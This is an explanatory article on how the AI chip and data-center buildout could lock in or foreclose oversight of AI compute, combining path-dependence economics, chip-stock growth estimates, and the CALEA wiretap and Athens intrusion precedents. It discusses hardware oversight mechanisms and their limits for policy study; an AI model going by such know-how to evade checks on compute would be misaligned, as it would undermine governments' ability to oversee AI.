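# Lock-in of oversight architecture during the AI infrastructure buildout

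## What oversight architecture is and how infrastructure choices become hard to reverse

Oversight architecture is the set of physical features, software, records, legal rights and ownership arrangements that let an outside party check or restrict what computing equipment does. The outside party may be a regulator, a foreign inspector or the equipment's maker. The most important equipment for artificial intelligence is the AI chip, a data-center processor, such as an Nvidia GPU, that trains and runs AI models. Companies and governments are installing these chips, and the buildings and power lines that serve them, faster than anyone is writing rules for overseeing them. This creates a risk of lock-in, because by the time governments decide what kind of oversight they want, the hardware, contracts and habits already in place may have made some kinds too expensive or too hard to agree on.

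Two works warn that the time to establish AI oversight may be limited. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI later, and counts the spread of untracked chips among them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that oversight through hardware is practical while only a few firms make the chips, a situation that will not last indefinitely. Both works assume that infrastructure becomes harder to change over time, a kind of claim economists have debated since the 1980s.

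### Why hardware is a point of oversight

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long survey, gives the usual case for governing AI through hardware, which starts from how chips differ from data and algorithms. Anyone can copy a data set or a published algorithm at almost no cost, and removing the original leaves the copies in place. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and owners can keep other people from using them. A chip's capacity is also finite, so computing power that one user is using is not available to another. Large collections of chips are easy to spot because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity.

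Hardware also has measurable quantities that rules can refer to. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required US companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to report large computing clusters. President Trump ended these requirements by revoking the order in January 2025, but an order cannot add a missing component to chips that are already in use.

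According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, whose figures date from 2020 to 2023, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPU design. Barnett, writing in August 2026, still describes the supply chain for these chips as extremely concentrated. A rule for a few designers and factories therefore covers nearly every new chip, while a rule about chips already sold has to be applied to every owner. Barnett considers it considerably easier to track new chips than those already in circulation, and this difference is much of the case for acting early.

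The approach has limits unrelated to lock-in. Finding a data center does not reveal what is running inside it. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but the finished model can run on a few. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation that a given ability requires, by threefold to sixtyfold a year according to estimates Barnett cites. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years at the low rate and less than 10^21 at the high rate. A scheme based on counting chips could therefore become ineffective even if every infrastructure choice had been sensible, so the loss of an oversight option is not by itself evidence of lock-in.

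### From the chip to the grid connection

An AI chip shares a package with fast memory. Manufacturers mount these packages on a circuit board, along with the parts that supply power and small chips that hold firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. A device's maker can usually update its firmware after sale. The boards go into servers such as Nvidia's DGX H100, which holds eight H100 chips and draws 10.2 kilowatts.

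Fast network links join servers into a cluster that can work on a single training run. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. At eight chips per server, that is 2,500 servers drawing about 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking and cooling. The building provides cooling, backup power and locked doors. The grid connection (the substation, power lines and utility agreement) determines how much electricity the site can draw. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* puts a large Microsoft data center in Iowa at probably more than 100 megawatts, and cites an estimate that only around 140 data centers of that class existed in 2023.

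Oversight can operate at any of these layers. A chip can produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. The links between servers can limit how many chips work together. Inspectors and cameras can monitor a building, and electricity records or satellite images can reveal undeclared sites. But the layers often belong to different parties. Most AI developers rent their computing power, so the firm that trains a model may own neither the chips nor the building, and a right to inspect one layer may give no access to another. The layers also wear out at very different rates, so decisions about chips and substations bind for different lengths of time.

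### Path dependence and lock-in

Path dependence is the way earlier choices change how difficult or likely later ones are. Lock-in is its strong form, in which an alternative has become too difficult to adopt or agree on, even if people would now prefer it. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, warned that looser use of "path dependence" amounts to the claim that "history matters", and limited the term to processes in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely because leaving the path keeps getting harder.

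An urn model shows how early choices can become hard to reverse. The urn starts with one red ball and one black, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same color. The first draw raises the drawn color's share from a half to two thirds. If the urn later holds 500 balls of each color, one more draw raises the share from 50% to only about 50.05%. The proportions eventually settle, but they can settle anywhere, and the early draws mostly decide where. In this simple version, both colors survive. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) points to a theorem about a stronger version, with unbounded increasing returns, in which one color's share goes to 100% with probability one, though nobody can know beforehand which color it will be.

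Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, applied the idea to technology. Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half of the adopters (type R) naturally prefer A and half (type S) prefer B. Each technology improves as more people use it. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of past adopters, an S-type gets $a_S + s\,n_A$ from choosing A and $b_S + s\,n_B$ from choosing B, where $b_S > a_S$ and $s > 0$. The S-type gives up its natural favorite once

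$$n_A - n_B > \frac{b_S - a_S}{s}.$$

From then on, both types of adopter choose A, and its lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the argument, likewise describes lock-in as having a point after which every newcomer picks the same technology regardless of preference. Before that point, the lead moves at random until it eventually crosses the threshold in favor of one technology or the other.

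The subsidy needed to reverse lock-in grows with delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the S-type prefers B by 10 units and that each past adopter of a technology adds half a unit to its value. A lead of 21 adopters is then enough to lock in A. To get the next S-type to choose B, a government must pay more than $s(n_A - n_B) - (b_S - a_S)$, which is half a unit at a lead of 21 and 490 units at a lead of 1,000. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in, that the winner is not necessarily the efficient choice, and that expectations can make lock-in worse because people who foresee a winner join it sooner.

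### What holds an arrangement in place

The typewriter keyboard is the classic case. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine by trial and error to stop the typebars from jamming, and Remington took over manufacture in 1873. In David's account, the resulting layout, QWERTY, was far from secure. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs had no typebars and so didn't need the layout, and the home row of one rival keyboard, the "Ideal", held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Touch typing arrived late in the decade, and its first teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars also began to offer QWERTY.

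David attributes the outcome to three conditions. The first is compatibility. A machine is worth more to an office when many typists know its layout, and a typist's training is worth more when many offices own the machine. The second is scale, since the cost of the whole system of machines, typists and typing schools fell as one layout spread. The third is learning that is hard to undo. Manufacturers could change a keyboard at little expense, but typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. In AI data centers, too, the hardest parts to change may lie outside the hardware, since software, contracts and operating routines could outlast any particular chip.

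People keep using an old investment because it still yields benefits, while the alternative needs a large new outlay before it yields any. For example, the owner of 20,000 working chips that lack some security feature compares the cost of running them for another year with the price of 20,000 replacements. People often attribute this kind of persistence to sunk costs, but Pierson thinks the term is misleading, because to an economist a sunk cost can't be recovered and should not affect the next decision. Fixed costs matter to the chipmaker too. Designing a feature costs much less per chip if it goes into every chip than if only one country's buyers want it.

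Government purchasing can also make a technology hard to displace. In a 1990 study, Robin Cowan traced the dominance of light-water nuclear reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and slow the neutrons, to the US Navy's early choice of that design for submarines. Naval experience gave light water a head start, and public support extended it. By the time other designs were ready for the market, engineers knew much more about light-water reactors than about the alternatives. Cowan argued that light water may not have been the best choice in the long run, but this is hard to test because nobody gained comparable experience with the other designs.

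Buyers also committed to these reactors before they knew the real costs. According to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), the two leading manufacturers lost heavily on 14 turnkey plants, which they sold complete at low prices. Those prices led many utilities to underestimate costs, and they then ordered more plants without turnkey contracts. Actual construction and operating costs for the earliest commercial plants became available only after utilities had ordered most of the plants that exist today.

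Pierson expects these effects to be stronger in politics. Someone with a bad employer can look for another job, but a law applies to everyone, including people who dislike it. Political institutions seldom face competitors that could replace them, politicians have short time horizons, and most constitutions make change harder than inaction. Whoever has the authority to write rules can also write them so as to keep that authority. Interests are forming around AI infrastructure in the same way. Barnett notes that investors in the current data-center buildout are counting on continued progress in AI, and expects AI companies to lobby against restraint. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026), a conceptual paper without measurements, draws on earlier studies of infrastructure for a rough test of when lock-in is well advanced: other organizations have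 arranged their work around the system, taking part depends on having access to it, and nobody can replace it without serious disruption.

### The objection that durable things are merely durable

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have criticized this literature for decades. They dispute the evidence that QWERTY's best-known rival, the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, was better. David's case for it relies on US Navy experiments of the 1940s, in which retraining typists paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Their more general complaint, which Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) presented to a popular audience, is that the theory moves from the truism that some things last to the much stronger claim that people are stuck with something they should have dropped, which requires a further argument.

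In a 1995 article, which Pierson summarizes, they divide the cases by whether anyone could have done better. If people chose as well as they could with the information they had, later regret does not make the outcome inefficient. Only "remediable" path dependence, where a better option was feasible, has serious implications, and they expect it to be rare in markets because anyone who sees that an option will pay off in the long run can invest in it, protect it with patents and profit from it. Some laboratory evidence supports this. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested how likely participants were to stay with an inferior product in market experiments published in 2009, and Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that they found no instance of it. By contrast, Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability calculations and simple search experiments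 to study the origins of QWERTY, and judged that the results strongly supported David and Arthur.

The objection seriously weakens the keyboard as an example of waste, because if Dvorak's layout was no faster, the world lost nothing by ignoring it. It is less of a problem for applying path dependence to oversight. Pierson explains that markets can correct a poor choice when an investor can profit from the better option, but no one can patent a better public institution. Oversight of AI hardware has the same difficulty, since most of the benefit of an inspectable chip goes to rivals, foreign governments and the public, and little goes to the company that pays for it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) identifies one private incentive, which is that makers of auditable chips could gain access to more markets. But that incentive exists only if governments open their markets to such chips and close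 them to others.

Liebowitz and Margolis are still right that the burden of proof falls on whoever claims lock-in. That person has to name an alternative that was feasible when people made the choice, or is feasible now, show that the people concerned would prefer it if they were starting afresh, and identify what stands in the way. The obstacle could be a switching cost well above what the alternative would have cost at the outset, or a party that can refuse the change. The most telling evidence comes when equipment wears out. The keyboard layout has outlasted the typewriters of 1900, so the durability of those machines cannot explain its survival. If a feature missing from one generation of chips is easily added to the next, the omission lasts only until the old chips are retired.

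### Missing oversight and bad oversight

Either a lack of oversight or a flawed form of it can become entrenched. Owners can fill data centers with equipment that outsiders have no way to check, or a government or company can install a means of checking that is insecure, intrusive or controlled by one side, and that nobody manages to remove.

Most recent writing about closing windows of opportunity concerns missing oversight. In a table, Barnett sorts fifteen possible losses by how far governments could reverse them. Losing track of existing chips is rated "difficult" to reverse, algorithmic progress "almost impossible", and a refusal by states to accept inspection "reversible". These are one author's judgments, and they are not always consistent. The text says widespread proliferation of chips might be effectively irreversible, which is harsher than the table's rating. The paper's purpose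 is to preserve the option of halting AI development, and the table has no row for a monitoring system that serves one side and remains in place.

The Clipper chip, a device from the US National Security Agency, is a well-known precedent for bad oversight. It was supposed to improve security but contained a back door through which officials could read private data. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), broadly favors hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or the equipment around it that help to check or enforce a rule on its use. CNAS contrasts the Clipper chip with Apple's Secure Enclave, a module in iPhones and MacBooks that also builds control into hardware but blocks unauthorized software while protecting the owner's privacy.

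Missing oversight and bad oversight need opposite fixes, and different people can block them. Fixing missing oversight means retrofitting equipment that is already built or installed, or waiting for it to be replaced, and the equipment's owners can resist. Fixing bad oversight means taking power away from whoever holds it. Control can stay one-sided even when the technology is easy to adjust. For example, CNAS describes a mechanism that would limit how many exported chips can communicate at high speed. Its settings could be updated so that a whole generation of hardware is not tied to one approach, but the exporter would control them. A foreign government that found this arrangement intolerable would have a reason to make its own chips.

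### Four questions for any case

Because the word lock-in covers so much, a particular choice about AI infrastructure needs breaking down before anyone can say how far it binds.

1. What is being fixed? It may be a circuit, a firmware key, a contract, a building's location or a legal right of entry. With the typewriter it was the memory of the typists.

2. For how long? The answer depends on when the equipment is due for replacement, and on whether the next generation has to remain compatible with the last.

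3. What would a later change cost, and who must agree to it? The cost of a change and the consent it needs can diverge. A firmware update may cost almost nothing and still depend on one company's willingness to sign it, while a new building is expensive but may need only its owner's decision and a permit.

4. Which forms of oversight does the choice open, and which does it close? A meter on a building's power supply can show that a large cluster is running and leave open whether it is training a model or serving customers. A chip that answers only to its maker's servers may help one government enforce its export rules and be useless for a treaty, because the other parties have no reason to trust the answers.

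## How quickly chips, buildings and grid connections are replaced

If today's AI chips lack a feature, how much that will matter depends on how fast companies add newer chips and how long the old ones last. During a boom, how fast companies add chips matters far more. Buildings, power connections and some contracts outlast the chips they serve, so a choice made about any of them can constrain several generations of hardware.

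### The pace of the buildout

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In February they expected to spend about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

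Spending is an indirect measure of the installed stock, the AI chips in use at a given time. Chips differ greatly in computing power, so the research organization Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match them. One of Google's seventh-generation TPU chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year before. Perhaps only 12 to 16 million of them were running, because chips take a quarter or two to go into operation after they are sold.

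Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales grow steadily and owners retire few chips, the stock eventually grows at the same rate. About 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the stock at the end of 2025 were sold that year. Selling 2.5 times as many in 2026 would bring the stock to about 53 million, or 2.7 times its size a year earlier, which roughly matches the growth in sales. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

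Nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the stock's current doubling time. An older Epoch AI figure of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 includes the surge that followed ChatGPT. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

### How long each layer lasts

Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers seven to 40 years. These are accounting estimates. A company spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life, so a longer life means a smaller yearly expense and higher reported profit. The investor Michael Burry thinks big technology companies assume lives that are too long, and estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper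 (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, objects that the accounting isn't proved right just because old chips still work, since they may not earn enough to justify their price.

Most of this argument doesn't matter for oversight, because a chip that is no longer profitable to run can still train a model, and the physical evidence suggests that chips keep working for a long time. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Google's cloud division shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. Neither company did so because the chips had stopped working. Staff at one US computing center replaced six cards among 448 A100s that they ran for 895 days and 608 H100s that they ran for 146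 days, a rate of 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on only about two replacements in five months, so it is weak evidence about chips in their sixth year, but it is far below the 9% a year that people often quote. According to Zeoli, the higher figure comes from counting interrupted jobs at Meta, most of which a restart could fix.

Firmware has no fixed life, because a chip's maker can rewrite it for as long as the maker supports the chip. In August 2025, Nvidia ended support for the V100's generation, eight years after its launch, in CUDA, the software most AI programs need to run on Nvidia chips. If firmware support ends on a similar schedule, a chip could keep working for years after its maker stops releasing updates that could add new features.

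A building with a 40-year life could house six or seven generations of six-year servers, but some new buildings may not last that long. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes Meta's fabric-covered halls in Ohio, which the company announced in July 2025 and eight of which were standing by April 2026. They are faster to build than steel and concrete halls but less durable. Using a tent also does not shorten the wait for a utility connection, power equipment or cooling.

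The grid connection stays with the site when the chips are replaced. New chips don't require a new substation unless the owner wants more power than the old one can deliver, so connections have no regular replacement cycle like the six-year cycle for servers. The best time to attach conditions to a connection is when a developer applies for it or asks to enlarge it, because the utility can still refuse.

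Contracts vary more. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. Meta's lease payments on two data center projects, in Texas and Louisiana, will start in 2028 and 2029. The parties have therefore agreed on terms for buildings that nobody will use for years. Adding any right of inspection that they left out would require renegotiating the contract or passing a law that overrides it.

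A long contract doesn't always keep the same user in a data center. Colossus 1 in Tennessee opened in 2024 to serve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of it, with computing power equal to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. An inspection right would have carried over automatically if it were attached to the building, but not if it were written into xAI's operating practices.

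### How long a redesign takes

Changes deeper in the hardware take longer. A firmware change takes about one or two months, and a manufacturer can introduce it at almost any point in production. Adding a small controller to the circuit board might take a few months, but other board changes take longer. Rearranging the memory, for instance, depends on parts that are in short supply. A change to the die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, takes more than two years. These rough estimates exclude the time needed to agree on what the feature should do.

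Nvidia recently began shipping its Rubin generation and expects to follow it with Feynman in 2028. If engineers began a change to the die in December 2026, it would probably come too late for the first Feynman chips. A firmware change could still reach most Rubin chips, and a board change could reach some of them.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its activity. They thought one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years from the start of serious work, after which owners could retrofit it to existing chips. Fitting it to millions of chips would take more time. They expected most of the verification methods they reviewed to need years of research. Physical inspection was an exception, because inspectors can start counting chips as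 soon as they have access to the building.

Lightwave's *The death of the cookie-cutter data center*, by a product manager at a company that sells power equipment, gives 18 to 36 months as the time from conception to completion of a data center, and up to 18 months for delivery of transformers, backup generators and switchgear. An operator has to settle much of the electrical design before ordering these parts. The fastest projects take less time. Bontigui and colleagues report that a recent one-story building in Iowa took about 11 months to deliver, compared with 18 to 20 for an older two-story building in Virginia, and estimate that prefabrication cuts seven to nine months from construction.

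Quick construction helps oversight by shortening the wait for an improved design, but hinders it by shortening the time in which a government can ask for one. Prefabrication adds to both effects because companies copy the same module across many sites, spreading both the features and the omissions of the standard design. Large campuses leave more room to change the design later. According to Lightwave, operators who once repeated a single blueprint through five phases now fix the design of only the first two, because chips and power systems are changing too quickly to plan further ahead.

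### How fast new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose that on a certain day every new chip starts to ship with some oversight feature, and that the installed stock on that day is $S$. If the stock doubles every $d$ months, it will be $S \times 2^{t/d}$ after $t$ months. If nobody retires anything, the old chips still amount to $S$, so their share of the total is

$$\frac{S}{S \times 2^{t/d}} = 2^{-t/d}.$$

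If total computing power doubles every nine months, the share from existing chips falls to 40% after one year and 16% after two. The two-year share is 19% if the doubling time is ten months and 63% if it is 36 months.

Ignoring retirements makes little difference while the stock is growing this fast. By the same formula, only 0.4% of the stock is more than six years old at a nine-month doubling time. Even if owners scrapped every chip after three years, they would remove about 6% of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also leaves retirements out of its totals, because shipments from the last two years make up a large majority of all computing power.

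The assumption that every new chip has the feature from the first day is much more optimistic. Nvidia's move from the A100 to the H100 gives a rough test. In Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly sales by chip, the H100 first appears in the third quarter of 2022. Over the next two years, the cumulative computing power of the Nvidia chips in the table grew about 18-fold, so the formula would put the older generation at about 6% of the total. In the table it was about 9%, because Nvidia kept selling A100s, and a version of them for China, until the end of 2023. About two fifths of the older generation's computing power in the table was sold after the H100 arrived. The older generation's true share of the total was higher than 9%, because the table leaves out A100s sold before 2022.

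The older generation made up about 22% of chips by number. This share is a better guide to inspectors' workload, because they have to find and check every chip, however slow.

Adoption by only some chipmakers would matter more than a slow changeover. Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60% of all AI computing power, with Google and Amazon making much of the rest. If a fraction $c$ of new computing power has the feature, the share without it after $t$ months is

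$$1 - c\,(1 - 2^{-t/d}).$$

If 60% of new chips had the feature ($c = 0.6$) and the stock doubled every nine months, 49% of the stock would still lack it after two years, and that share would never fall below 40%. Getting Google and Amazon to agree to include the feature would then achieve more than waiting for old chips to be retired.

### Why old chips still matter when they are a small share

Chips without the feature can become a small share of the total and still provide a lot of computing power. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, it would grow from about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to more than 330 million after a 24-month redesign, all without the feature. Two years after the new chips begin to ship, the older ones would be only 16% of the total, but they would still have over six times the computing power of the entire end-2026 stock. Each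 further nine months of delay before the new design ships would double the computing power without the feature.

Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. The online reference Longterm Wiki estimates that the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. If training a model today takes 20,000 chips three months, the central estimate implies that in two years 2,500 of the same chips could train an equally able model in the same time. The range is about 700 to 6,100 chips. The central estimate is equivalent to a 2.8-fold improvement each year, which is close to the low end of the range that Barnett cites, so the number of chips needed could be even smaller. Epoch AI likewise expects smaller and cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly.

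How far this undermines a rule depends on its purpose. If a government wants to know what the leading developers are doing, old chips matter somewhat less as their share of the world's computing power falls. The leaders want the newest chips, and a developer left with a sixth of the world's computing power, scattered among many owners, would struggle to keep up. Old chips are a bigger problem for a government that wants to stop anyone from training a model above some fixed level of danger. The number of old chips stays the same while the number needed to train such a model falls, so they could be used for more violations every year.

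*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines this second kind of rule. It concludes that as the computing power needed for a violation falls, controls on new chips and on facilities already under monitoring would still be workable, but finding hidden facilities would become intractable. Chips that nobody recorded before the new features arrived could therefore remain a problem long after they make up only a small share of the total.

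Newer chips do more computation per unit of electricity, so an owner whose site has no spare power may replace working chips early. If someone buys the old chips and uses them elsewhere, the installed stock does not shrink, and the old chips may have moved from a large, conspicuous building to a smaller, less noticeable one.

### What a slump would change

The nine-month doubling time probably can't last through a full redesign and the two years after it. Four years at that pace would multiply the stock about 40-fold. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so annual spending would have to grow about 14-fold. It would rise from TrendForce's $957 billion for 2026 to more than $13 trillion in 2030. For comparison, $1 trillion is close to 1% of the world's current yearly output. Spending could grow that much only if AI sped up the economy dramatically.

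Companies are also running short of their own money for the buildout. Over the year to September 2026, the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital investment, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by five companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow that quarter. Further growth therefore depends more on lenders and investors, who can change their minds quickly.

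At a nine-month doubling time, chipmakers sell new computing power at a yearly rate equal to about 92% of the existing stock. If spending stopped growing and sales stayed at that level from the day the new chips appeared, old chips would make up 35% of computing power two years later, compared with 16% in the boom. A 36-month doubling time would mean a slump, with sales over those two years averaging about two thirds below their starting level.

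The timing of a slump matters as much as its depth. In the table, the installed stock at the time of the decision equals 1, and the redesign is assumed to take 24 months.

| Doubling time during the redesign | Doubling time afterwards | Old chips when the new design ships | Total stock 24 months later | Old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 9 months | 6.3 | 40 | 16% |
| 36 months | 36 months | 1.6 | 2.5 | 63% |
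| 9 months | 36 months | 6.3 | 10 | 63% |
| 36 months | 9 months | 1.6 | 10 | 16% |

An early slump would help because the number of unequipped chips would grow slowly while engineers and negotiators worked. A boom followed by a slump is the worst case, because companies would fill their data centers with the old design and then stop buying before chips with the new design could outnumber the old ones. Retirements would also begin to matter. With a 36-month doubling time, a quarter of the stock would be more than six years old, and the share of old chips would depend heavily on whether owners scrapped them or kept them running to save money.

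In those conditions a government could no longer rely on new purchases to spread an oversight feature. It would need firmware updates, retrofits or inspections of existing hardware, and would be asking owners to pay for them just as their income was falling. Buildings would pose the same difficulty, because operators might never build the later phases of a campus, whose designs they have left open, and only the existing sites would be available for oversight.

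## Wiretap access in telephone networks

In October 1994, Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which required American telephone companies to keep their networks open to court-ordered wiretaps. The law is still in force 32 years later, so there is a long record of what happens when a government requires private companies to build oversight into rapidly changing equipment.

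### How new telephone technology threatened wiretaps

On the old copper network, police could tap a telephone by finding the pair of wires that ran to the subscriber's home. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) describes how this became harder. Call forwarding sent calls to other numbers, and cellular phones had no fixed line. After the breakup of the Bell system, police had to deal with many companies instead of settling problems privately with a single local monopoly. In 1992, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies had trouble tapping forwarded calls, fiber lines and an early digital service called ISDN. It also found that the FBI had not adequately defined what it needed.

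Courts could already order a telephone company to help with a wiretap, but no court had decided whether the company had to design its network to make wiretaps possible. CALEA settled that question without giving police any new power to listen, so its supporters could present it as preserving a long-standing police ability.

### What carriers had to build

When a carrier received a court order, its network had to be able to separate one subscriber's communications from everyone else's and identify whom the subscriber was calling and who was calling them. The carrier had to deliver this information to the police at a location outside its premises, without alerting the subscriber or exposing other people's calls. A carrier employee had to take part in activating any wiretap at its switches, the machines that route calls, so the police could not operate the system alone.

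Congress left the engineering to industry. No police agency could demand a particular design or forbid a new feature, and a carrier that followed a published industry standard counted as compliant. Private networks and "information services", such as stored email, were exempt. Carriers had no duty to decrypt messages that customers had encrypted themselves.

The government had to pay for any changes it required to equipment that carriers had installed on or before January 1, 1995, 68 days after the law passed. If a carrier asked for payment and the Attorney General did not agree, the equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Congress authorized $500 million for these payments. Carriers generally had to pay for changes to newer equipment. The technical requirements took effect in October 1998.

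### How long compliance took

According to GAO's *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996), the FBI had neither finalized its requirements nor paid for any changes by April 1996. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) reports that industry published a standard in December 1997 and that the Justice Department complained it lacked nine capabilities. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, ordered six of the nine in 1999. The industry went to court, and the FCC did not settle the matter until April 2002. One carrier estimated that the disputed features made up only 5% of what the police had asked for.

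The FCC postponed the deadline to June 2000, then gave many carriers further extensions, some until 2006. One carrier told auditors that the software generally took 18 to 24 months to develop. Most of the delay therefore came from disagreement about what to build and who should pay.

The FBI spent about $450 million on software licenses from a handful of switch manufacturers. Carriers could then install the software free on old and new switches alike, but activating it cost extra. Five landline carriers gave the auditors these figures for their switches:

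| Carrier | Older switches that complied | Newer switches that complied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 1,900 | 300 of 300 |
| B | 634 of 634 | 113 of 113 |
| C | Unknown | 270 of 270 |
| D | 989 of 1,311 | 380 of 380 |
| E | 1 of 290 | 222 of 222 |

The carriers with noncompliant switches said they were waiting for the FBI to pay for activation. Some old models may have been harder to modify, but carrier B had activated the software on all of its older switches. In 2005, the FBI agreed to pay two carriers about $2,500 per switch. At that price, activating the 2,511 noncompliant switches in the table would have cost about $6 million, little more than 1% of what the FBI had already spent on licenses. Another carrier asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered unjustified. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement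 Act* (2008) reports that Congress took back more than $40 million of the remaining money in 2007, which ended plans for further agreements.

Nobody knew how many switches complied nationally. The FBI estimated that 10% to 20% of landline switches complied in 2006, whereas the five carriers' figures work out to 54%. Carriers did not have to report their progress, and neither the FBI nor the FCC had a complete list of carriers.

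The older switches did not matter much, because people were moving to cellular phones. In 2004, portable devices accounted for 88% of authorized wiretaps. The FBI gave the auditors 57 examples of its experience with CALEA wiretaps, and none involved a problem with a landline. Sixteen were failures to intercept push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service that carriers had introduced before they had a way to tap it. Where carriers had activated the software, police often received data within a day, compared with up to several weeks before.

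### Extending the duty to the internet

A clause in CALEA let the FCC extend the law to a new service if that service replaced a substantial part of local telephone service and covering it was in the public interest. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) used this clause for the first time. It applied the duty to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary network, and gave them until May 2007 to comply.

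The 1994 House report stated that internet service providers were not subject to CALEA. The FCC reasoned that this exemption covered storing and processing information but not carrying messages, which was still telecommunications. A divided D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). Senator Patrick Leahy, the law's main sponsor, objected that Congress had designed it for the telephones of the time and had not intended this result, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*.

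The duty was therefore extended through a petition, an agency order and a lawsuit, without a new vote in Congress or a new reimbursement program. A further FCC order, *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), confirmed that carriers would generally pay for equipment installed after January 1, 1995.

### What the access cost in security

In March 2005, the Greek prime minister learned that someone was tapping his cellphone and those of at least 100 other people, including the mayor of Athens. The computer scientists Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis recount this in *The Athens Affair* (2007), an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Schneier's *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2007). They report that investigators found illegal software in four of Vodafone Greece's exchanges. Spinellis explains in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (2007)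 that the intruders had exploited the exchanges' capability for lawful wiretaps.

Vodafone had not bought that capability. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006), the manufacturer, Ericsson, supplied its basic elements with the equipment and charged millions of dollars for the other components operators needed to use it. A feature that Ericsson included for other customers thus created a risk for a company that was not using it. Prevelakis and Spinellis add that Vodafone mishandled important records and removed the software so quickly that it alerted the intruders. Vodafone was fined €76 million in 2006, and investigators still had not identified the culprits by the following year.

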